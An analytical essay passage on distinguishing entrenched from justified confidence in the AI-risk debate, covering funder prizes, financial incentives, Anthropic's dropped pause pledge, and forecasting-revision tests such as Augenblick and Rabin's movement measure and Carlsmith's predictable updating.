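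In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued mainly that if one careful developer stopped while the rest went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It promised instead to publish its safety plans and regular reports on the risks of its models.

The argument may well be correct, but it could have been made in 2023, when Anthropic also had rivals who might not stop. Anthropic could reply that it had hoped competitors or governments would make the same commitment by now, and that they hadn't. That is a legitimate reason to change a policy, but it is awkward for the founding thesis that a careful company at the frontier will lead the others to raise their standards, because here Anthropic weakened its own commitment in response to what the others did.

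Some of Anthropic's harshest critics share its fears about AI. One argued in an online post that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were all founded in the name of safety but have greatly increased the danger. The critic also accused Anthropic of giving the impression that it would not push the frontier forward, and then pushing it forward. It is hard to show whether Anthropic has made things better or worse, because no one can observe what would have happened if its founders had stayed at OpenAI.

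What Anthropic does to make a joint slowdown possible may be more revealing. If it drops its own pledge because only collective action works, it ought to spend heavily on getting collective action, even at fairly poor odds. A company that was merely rationalising would be content to observe that nobody else will stop. After an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September with a widely read warning, the heads of several AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, endorsed finding ways to "pace" the development of frontier AI, according to *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). In an earlier discussion under that critic's post, one participant put the chance that Anthropic could have reached a meaningful agreement with OpenAI and Google at about 10%, and thought it should hire full-time negotiators to try. Another put the chance at 1% or 2% and noted that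 such a deal might break competition law.

### Prizes for arguments against a funder's own view

Two large funders of work on AI risk have offered money to people who could show that the funders were wrong. Such offers suit a foundation because, if it loses faith in one cause, it can spend its money on another, such as malaria. It therefore has weaker structural reasons to persist in a view than the groups it supports.

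The FTX Future Fund, which distributed money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced the first prize in September 2022. It published its own estimates, including a 15% chance that, if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070, humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential through loss of control of AI. It offered $500,000 for an essay that moved that estimate below 7% or above 35%, and up to $1.5 million for a larger shift. The design was excellent because the fund had stated its starting point and would pay for movement in either direction, and outsiders could have seen whether it changed its view. Nobody won, because FTX collapsed amid fraud that November, before the deadline for entries.

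Open Philanthropy ran its AI Worldviews Contest the following year and divided $225,000 among six essays. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won one of the two top prizes for arguing that if investors expected AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone within thirty years, people would have less reason to save and long-term interest rates would be high, which they weren't. Quintin Pope won the other for disputing the idea that human evolution shows AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead of its good behaviour. The two second prizes went to David Wheaton, who put the chance that AI would by default learn to fake good behaviour in training below 1%, and Zach Freitas-Groff, who made estimates based on historical comparisons. The two third prizes went to Michael Cohen, who argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe, and Alex Bates, who argued that a better treatment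 of uncertainty lowers the estimated risk.

Most of these essays gave reasons to worry less about AI or to expect it later, so the judges were clearly willing to reward unwelcome conclusions. It is much harder to tell whether the essays changed anyone's mind. According to the announcement of the winners, the judges did not endorse every argument and sometimes valued a clear case for a conclusion they rejected. The announcement included no probabilities from before and after the contest. Their absence matters because, as Guess and Coppock's experiments show, people's opinion of the quality of evidence does not always match its effect on their beliefs.

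Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on powerful AI, according to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* in Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. The contest's prizes came to about 0.1% of that sum. This later spending doesn't settle the question, because a foundation that had lowered its estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 7% could still reasonably spend $205 million on preventing it.

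There is better evidence that Open Philanthropy's leaders could change their minds, though they moved toward greater concern about AI risk. In 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of MIRI under his own name and declined to recommend it to donors. In 2016, without a prize to prompt him, he publicly explained why he had come to take the dangers of advanced AI much more seriously, and his foundation went on to become the field's largest funder. An example of a major funder moving as far in the opposite direction after it had built up a staff and grantees would be more reassuring.

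### The argument from income

Critics of the view that AI is dangerous often say that its advocates have a financial incentive to hold it. American charities must disclose their leaders' pay in public tax filings, and critics of MIRI cite pay of about $600,000 a year for Yudkowsky and $235,000 for Soares. These critics say the donations would stop if the two men announced that AI was safe.

Defenders of MIRI reply that its opponents have far more to gain. One defender put the starting salary for a researcher on OpenAI's catastrophic-risk team at $310,000 to $460,000, plus perhaps $500,000 in shares. Barnett, who co-wrote the essay against Yudkowsky and Soares, could become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeds.

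A person's financial incentive to keep a view of AI risk depends on how much they would lose by changing their mind, not on their salary alone. Soares was a software engineer at Microsoft and Google before he joined MIRI and could probably earn more if he went back, so his $235,000 salary gives him little financial reason to keep his view. Yudkowsky's alternatives are less clear, since few employers need someone with his background, though he could probably live by writing. He has also said that a donor once gave him cryptocurrency, separately from his salary, partly so that he would feel free to change his mind. The gift resembles New York State's deal with the Long Island Lighting Company, in that both made it affordable to abandon a commitment. Few people in the dispute have anything similar.

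Employees of AI companies don't always need to think the risk is low to keep their jobs, as Hubinger's position at Anthropic shows. They may have more to lose by concluding that the company should stop. Some people are still prepared to accept that loss, as Kokotajlo was when he put his shares in OpenAI at risk.

Timing gives a little evidence about whether income shaped these views. Barnett says he had been arguing against AI risk in public since at least 2023, and had no plan to start a company until shortly before he did. Yudkowsky was alarmed long before there was money in AI safety. Income can't have caused a view that came first, but it can make the view harder to give up later. Barnett thinks people generally overrate the influence of money and that the opinions of one's social circle matter more. Friendships may well be the bigger influence in AI safety. Transformer reports that researchers,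 funders and company staff often work in the same few buildings and are sometimes married to each other.

If experts on both sides of the debate over AI risk depend equally on their views for a living, that dependence can't show which side is wrong. Suppose a reader thinks that a warning from a disinterested expert should double the odds that AI is dangerous, and that reassurance from another should halve them. She then learns that both experts earn their living from their opinions, so she multiplies the odds by only 1.2 for the warning and divides them by 1.2 for the reassurance. The two adjustments cancel, leaving her odds unchanged. She has good reason to rely less on either expert's word and more on their arguments, but no reason to move towards either conclusion.

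Her estimate would change only if she discounted one expert more heavily than the other. If the warning multiplied her odds by 1.5 and the reassurance still divided them by 1.2, her odds would rise by a factor of 1.25. She might reasonably discount the experts unequally because a possible billion dollars is a larger temptation than a salary, but that affects only how much she should trust them. The merits of Barnett's point about the difference between genes and neural networks would be the same if he were poor.

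Johnston shows how easily the accusation can be turned on the people making it. He used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from the weeks around Coxon's resignation and sorted them into nine lines of attack on people who warn about AI. A common attack was that these people's money came from suspect sources. Many of the most active accounts belonged to the White House, an investment firm with large stakes in AI, and political groups linked to the industry. Other accounts had no known ties to the industry. Johnston chose the accounts because they were spreading these attacks, so his figures can't be used to estimate how many sceptics in general have a financial interest. He also has a stake in the dispute, because he runs a group that campaigns to hold AI companies to account.

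Money can distort the debate without changing anyone's mind. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for discussion of its downsides. Another former employee said people avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. Readers who see only work that passes such a review will get a rosier picture than the researchers have. A charity that raises money by warning people has the opposite temptation, to publish its most frightening results first.

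### Researchers with one kind of skill

A safety researcher who could earn more elsewhere may be more attached to the work she knows how to do than to her income. Many people in AI safety trained in machine learning and enjoy it, and they often conclude that machine-learning research is the best way to make AI safe. One critic within the field finds this suspiciously convenient, since a halt to AI development would end much of that research.

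The most comfortable view for her is that AI is dangerous but that people with her training can make it safe. Nobody would need her work if AI were harmless, or if the danger were so great that only a worldwide halt would help. Surveys that collect only probabilities of catastrophe could miss this bias, because it affects what she thinks should be done about the danger more than how large she thinks it is.

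Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a neural network do, may be a field where careers have been built on a view of AI risk. Many young researchers have trained in it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest "misguided" and attributed it partly to the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, gave a simpler explanation in 2024: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients."

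In late 2025, however, Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its interpretability work. Neel Nanda, who leads its interpretability team and had done as much as anyone to popularise the field, argued publicly for the change. Like MIRI's leaders, he gave up part of a research programme he had helped to build. But he moved to related research that used most of the same skills, so he had less to lose than a specialist who decided that no technical work could help. Nanda has also objected that anyone who only wanted to enjoy machine learning could do so in many other places. His point holds for the decision to enter AI safety, but it doesn't explain how people already in the field choose a method.

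## Signs that would separate entrenchment from justified confidence

A sign of entrenchment is useful only if entrenched people show it more often than people whose confidence is justified. Neel Nanda gave up part of a research programme he had helped to build, while Steven Pinker has made the same argument about the motives of machines for at least ten years. Pinker may have kept his argument because it is a good one, so this difference alone does not show that Nanda has the more open mind.

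Suppose that 90% of entrenched people hold the same view after ten years, and that 70% of justifiably confident people do too. These figures are invented. Finding that someone's view hasn't changed then multiplies the odds that she is entrenched by

0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.3.

An observer who started with a 50% probability that the writer was entrenched should raise it only to 56% on finding that she kept her view, so her old articles provide little evidence. A change of mind would have been stronger evidence. Only 10% of entrenched people would have changed their view, against 30% of the others, so the odds of entrenchment would have fallen to a third of their starting value and the probability to 25%.

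Nobody knows what percentage of entrenched people show any given sign, because measuring it would require a group already known to be entrenched. Forecasting tournaments are a rough substitute, since they at least show who was wrong. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 people who made forecasts on 481 geopolitical questions over four years. Some of them often re-entered their previous forecast unchanged. On its own, this habit was almost uncorrelated with accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), but it was associated with slightly worse accuracy after controlling for how often and how far people revised.

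Forecasters who made small revisions tended to be more accurate. The average forecaster moved by 20 percentage points at a time, while the elite superforecasters moved by only 11 and revised more often. People who made small revisions had usually made better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Someone who goes from 30% to 33% after dramatic news may look stubborn, but in this tournament she would probably have been one of the better forecasters. The AI dispute lacks the scores needed to tell whether her confidence in her first forecast was justified.

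### Moving too much or too little

An outsider can sometimes detect irrational revisions without knowing what the right forecasts would have been. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, start from the idea that a person who keeps changing her mind should be learning something. They square each change in her probability and add up the squares, and call the total *movement*. They measure her uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 50% and zero when she is sure. A rational forecaster's expected movement equals the expected fall in her uncertainty. If she will eventually learn the answer, her uncertainty will end at zero, so

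expected movement = *p*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is her first forecast.

Two coin tosses show how this works. The chance that both land heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in probability. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 0.25² = 0.0625. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50%, and the second coin sends it to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty.

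Two hypothetical commentators each give a 50% chance that an AI system will pass some test by December, so the expected movement for each is 0.25. The system passes.

| | Successive forecasts | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Restless commentator | 50%, 80%, 40%, 80%, 100% | 0.45 |
| Steady commentator | 50%, 60%, 70%, 85%, 100% | 0.065 |

Too much movement in a person's beliefs suggests that she overreacts to news or forgets what she knew before. Too little suggests that she underreacts or, closer to entrenchment, that she reads whatever happens as support for her first impression.

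But neither commentator has clearly done anything wrong. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of a total movement above about 2.07, and the restless commentator is far below that. Too little movement in a single series can never be strong evidence of irrationality. Suppose a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe, and has a 1.4% chance of making one on each of the last 50 days, so he starts with an even chance of winning. If he avoids gaffes, a rational observer raises the probability by about one point a day until it reaches 100%, and her total movement is about 0.005. Half of all rational observers in this position would show this pattern, even though it looks like slowly talking oneself into a belief.

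The test has a worse blind spot for anyone interested in entrenchment. A person who says 90% every year, regardless of the news, has no movement and no fall in uncertainty, so the two match perfectly. She moves only when the answer arrives, by 0.1² = 0.01 if she was right and by 0.9² = 0.81 if she was wrong. Suppose she does this on many questions and is right 90% of the time. Her average movement is

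(0.9 × 0.01) + (0.1 × 0.81) = 0.09,

which is exactly what the rule requires, although she ignored everything that happened in between.

Augenblick and Rabin recommend the practical version of their test only when the forecasts have a total movement of at least 3. If each question starts at 90%, this takes about 33 questions. Few people known for a view of AI risk have published a series of probabilities for anywhere near that many questions, and the question they care about most may have no answer until 2100.

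By this test, the estimates of more than three thousand forecasters from the tournament that Atanasov and colleagues studied moved, on average, 20% more than they should have. Forecasters whose estimates moved a lot on one question tended to show the same pattern on others. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people generally make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence. If that holds for AI, someone could look open-minded because she revises her estimate after every product launch, and still be slow to accept the one result that ought to change her mind.

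### Revisions that anyone could have predicted

People who are slow to accept strong evidence will tend to revise their views in several small steps in the same direction. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, proposed looking for this pattern. A good forecast already reflects everything the forecaster knows, including her past revisions, so those revisions shouldn't help predict the next one.

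Suppose some news justifies raising a probability from 30% to 50%. An efficient forecaster might go 30%, 50%, 47%, 52%, 49%, moving at once and then adjusting slightly as minor news comes in. A slow one might go 30%, 35%, 40%, 45%, 50%. After her second step an onlooker could guess her third, and she could have gone straight to 50%. Nordhaus examined forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and in 50 of his 51 tests, revisions tended to go in the same direction as earlier ones.

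Forecasters may revise their forecasts slowly partly to protect their reputations. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) looked at about 1,200 forecast revisions and found that forecasters absorbed news slowly, as though they disliked the inconsistency of a large, sudden change. Such a forecaster may change her mind completely as soon as the news arrives but revise her published numbers gradually to avoid looking inconsistent, so that the numbers seem entrenched even though her beliefs are not.

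Kokotajlo's published dates are weak evidence that he updates too slowly. He moved them later three times in a row between April 2025 and January 2026, then earlier three times in a row by November 2026. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, six revisions would change direction at most once about 19% of the time. The dates also refer to different milestones. And a run of later dates can be rational, because each year without general AI rules out the earliest possibilities and moves the median slightly later until other news arrives.

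Adding more forecasters helps less than it seems to. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks people who have given at least two dated forecasts. Most moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, many moved them later in 2025, and everyone who changed between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. These people were watching the same models come out, so their forecasts are not independent tests. The post also groups the forecasts into only four periods and mixes several definitions of general AI. Augenblick and Rabin's test wouldn't work on dates, because a two-year change might be large or small depending on how uncertain the forecaster was.

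The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel may eventually supply better data. In spring 2026, when the institute compared the panel's answers on AI's importance, it had asked that question only twice. That gives one revision per person, and Nordhaus's test requires at least two revisions per person.

### Growing more worried with every model

Sceptics who become more alarmed each time a better AI appears might also seem to be revising their views a little at a time. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for Open Philanthropy, had noticed this pattern in himself, and in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) he works out when it is a mistake.

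As Rosenberg and colleagues' example of a crux showed, a rational person can often predict the direction of her next revision, because an unlikely large fall can balance a likely small rise. In Carlsmith's version, written before GPT-5 existed, you put the risk of doom at 42% and are 80% sure that GPT-6 will be frightening enough to raise it to 50%. You can't raise it to 50% today, because there is a 20% chance that GPT-6 will be unimpressive and lower it to 10%.

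You should never think there is more than a 1 in *x* chance that new evidence will make your probability *x* times as high. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should be at least 90% sure that she will never reach 10%. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at 0.00002%, so he should have thought there was at most a 0.01% chance of ever seeing evidence that would justify 0.2%. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of doom should think it less than 1% likely that she will ever fall to 99%.

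Some sceptical positions are harder to defend than they sound, because an estimate should already account for evidence that might arrive later. A sceptic might say she will keep her probability of doom below one in a thousand until a leading journal publishes the case for it. If she admits there is a 10% chance of such a paper, and that it would take her above 1%, her estimate should already be above 0.1 × 1%, or one in a thousand.

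Carlsmith noticed a similar mistake in his own estimates. In 2021 he published a 5% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced systems would exist by then. Together these imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such systems exist by 2070. He realised that he expected to be much more worried than that once they arrived, and soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

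Some people should still expect to grow more worried before they relax. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are floating down a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of killing you, so your risk is 8%. A mile along, there will be a sign if the river is safe. You will probably see no sign, and your risk will then rise to 10%, although you will probably survive. Similarly, a sceptic who expects powerful AI but thinks it will probably be harmless should become modestly more worried as it arrives. If she were on the river, a jump from 8% to 50% on seeing no sign would mean either that she had learned something surprising about the waterfall or that 8% was never her real estimate.

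The fear people feel when a danger seems close can also be mistaken. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that her estimate of the chance of a crash will rise sharply once she is in her seat, but she shouldn't raise it in advance. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self's views on AI more than his present ones, because his future self will have seen more, but he calls this a judgement call.

Carlsmith also warns against taking the arithmetic too seriously. Someone asked for the chance that the next president will be a potato might say one in 10⁵⁰ and, a moment later, one in 10⁴⁰. She made up both numbers, so the change doesn't mean she received enormously strong evidence. Carlsmith's concern about AI swings from day to day, perhaps because, as Grace suggested to him, people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once. One of his readers calculated that a rational person should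 assign a probability of less than 0.5% to their estimate swinging between 20% and 30% ten times in a row.

Checking people's old estimates can discourage them from updating fully. A sceptic who raises her estimate of AI risk from 0.1% to 20% shows that her first figure was a bad one. She may stop at 2% to look consistent, especially if her audience treats every large revision as a failure of rationality. Carlsmith thinks she should say "oops" and go to 20%.

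### What people do when the news is bad for their view

Most people in the dispute publish no probabilities. As Tetlock and colleagues point out in *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), a claim that something "might happen" can mean a probability of 10% or 90%. Outsiders therefore have to judge from people's behaviour whether their confidence is justified or entrenched.

The best behavioural sign is probably that someone said in advance what would change her mind, and then changed it when that happened. An entrenched person can make the same promise, but to keep it she would have to give up the belief. Good examples are scarce. Among those more worried about AI risk, Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards, and dropped its unilateral commitment in 2026. The LessWrong post *Consider chilling out in 2028* proposed a date for reconsidering, but its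 author admitted he didn't know how to define the condition precisely. Among the less worried, Gary Marcus wrote that the risk from general AI becomes a relevant topic only if AI can outcompete human scientists. AI has since done so in parts of mathematics, and he did not withdraw anything when he printed the passage.

One innocent explanation for breaking such a promise is that the condition was badly chosen. Many people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to beat the world chess champion, and they were right to drop the idea once they saw how narrow the winning machine was. Marcus could say that mathematics is a special case because a computer can check every step of a proof. Anthropic could say that it had counted on rivals to follow. These excuses are more believable from people who point out the flaw before the condition is met, or who replace the condition with another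 that they could just as easily fail.

Equal scrutiny is much harder to see from outside. In 2018 Carlsmith overheard a worried researcher say that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort, but people rarely state a double standard so openly. On the other side, Ed Zitron relied on an unusually pessimistic estimate of Facebook's audience. However, everyone relies on some studies and rejects others, and Kelly's defence of looking harder at unwelcome evidence applies to much of what looks unfair. Observers also have their own opinions about which studies are good, so they tend to think people who share those opinions are being fair.

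People can test themselves more easily. A researcher could read how an experiment was done, write down how convincing she would find a result in either direction, and only then look at the result. If she does this for twenty papers, she will have a record of her standards that she can't revise afterwards, and she can publish it so that others have it too.

When a prediction fails, defenders of a theory usually add something to it. Lakatos considered such an addition respectable if it predicts something new. Lifland and colleagues, the "AI 2027" forecasters, have met this standard on capabilities. They improved their model in August 2026, when their dates moved only slightly. In a separate update that November, after METR's report, they predicted a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which could be proved wrong quite soon. The reply that concern about AI "isn't about imminence" is reasonable,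 but no outcome could prove wrong a person who relies on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who think AI is manageable, say that the core of their thesis is a causal account of how technology affects society, "not any of the specific impacts that it might or might not have". They add that many readers find the thesis "almost tautological". A framework can be true and useful without predicting much, but then readers can't count its survival as evidence for it. Their more specific claim, that organisations will take decades to absorb AI, is a better test of whether their confidence is justified.

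Predictions that both camps could have made can't separate entrenchment from justified confidence, and forecasts of AI benchmark scores seem to fall in this group. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a founder of Mechanize, disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive, largely because they interpret benchmark scores differently. Even if both predicted next year's scores perfectly, that wouldn't show which of them is right.

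Admitting an error before anyone demands it is a better sign when the error matters. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them. According to the magazine Prospect, the Mayo Clinic has since increased its number of radiologists by 55%, and Hinton has withdrawn the prediction. He deserves some credit, but the failure was famous, and conceding it did not weaken his warnings about extinction. Carlsmith's admission that his 5% estimate was too low was less necessary and closer to his main subject, though the correction moved him further in the direction he already leaned.

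Counting admissions of error within each camp is misleading, because people who admit a fundamental error may leave the camp. Douglas Hofstadter made the clearest admission from the dismissive side, but once he had said that his core beliefs about machines were collapsing, he no longer belonged to that side. A survey of the remaining sceptics would miss him and might suggest that sceptics never admit to anything. The same would happen with a prominent alarmed researcher who decided that the danger was imaginary and went back to ordinary engineering. People may also have admitted nothing because they made no serious errors, or because nobody remembers the errors they made.

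Another good sign is that people become less confident when one of their main arguments fails. One of MIRI's critics says that MIRI didn't, and sceptics who switch from calling AI weak to calling it manageable invite the same charge. The accused can reply that the failed argument never mattered much to them. Outsiders usually can't check this, because hardly anyone publishes how much weight they give each argument. Carlsmith's 65% and 8% are a rare exception. If he raised the first number and kept the second, his total would have to rise, and readers could check whether it did.

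Betting is the last sign and probably the weakest, though many people in the dispute admire it. A bet shows that someone is sincere, but most entrenched people are sincere too, and overconfidence may even make them keener to bet. Paul Ehrlich chose the metals for his bet with Julian Simon, lost, paid up, and became no less sure that civilisation was heading for collapse. Refusing to bet is just as hard to interpret, since some people dislike gambling or can't afford it, and a bet on the end of the world is difficult to settle. The bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage runs until the end of 2027, when the loser will owe money to charity. What he writes in the following month will be more informative than his decision to bet.

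### Diagnosing other people

An observer who goes through an opponent's record looking for signs like these will almost certainly find one. Suppose that each of six signs appears, for innocent reasons, in 30% of people whose confidence is justified. If the signs are independent, the chance that such a person shows at least one is

1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88%.

An observer who hoped to find an opponent entrenched would think she was. His own side would look just as bad if he searched its archives, but he is less likely to do that. He could guard against this bias by choosing the signs of entrenchment before he examines anyone's record, then applying them to both the opponent and an equally prominent ally. If he finds an innocent explanation for each of the ally's lapses, he should spend as long looking for innocent explanations of the opponent's.

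Several signs together are also weaker evidence than they appear. Six signs that each multiply the odds by 1.3 would together multiply them by nearly 5 if they were independent, but they often share a cause, such as a person's profession. A forecaster who publishes numbers, dates and corrections as part of her job will look open-minded by almost every measure, while a newspaper columnist who publishes none of these may change her mind just as readily. If one camp has more forecasters, it could easily be mistaken for the more open-minded one.

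People can also learn to fake these signs. A writer can add a paragraph on what would change her mind, lower her estimate slightly each year, say from 90% to 88%, and apologise for a small mistake. She has good reason to appear open-minded, because Kristal and Dorison found that observers keep trusting leaders who change course after pledging to do so. The signs hardest to fake are those that require her to give up something she cares about, such as an audience, a grant or the belief itself. These signs are rare, so for most people an honest observer won't know whether their confidence is justified.

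An entrenched person may still be right. If her confidence would have been the same whatever the evidence showed, it is not evidence for or against her view. Someone who became more worried about AI because she was so sure of the danger should undo that change but go no further, and the same applies to someone reassured by a sceptic whose certainty was just as fixed. A doctor in 1970 who would have gone on blaming cigarettes for lung cancer whatever the studies found was entrenched, but his patients would still have been wise to stop smoking.
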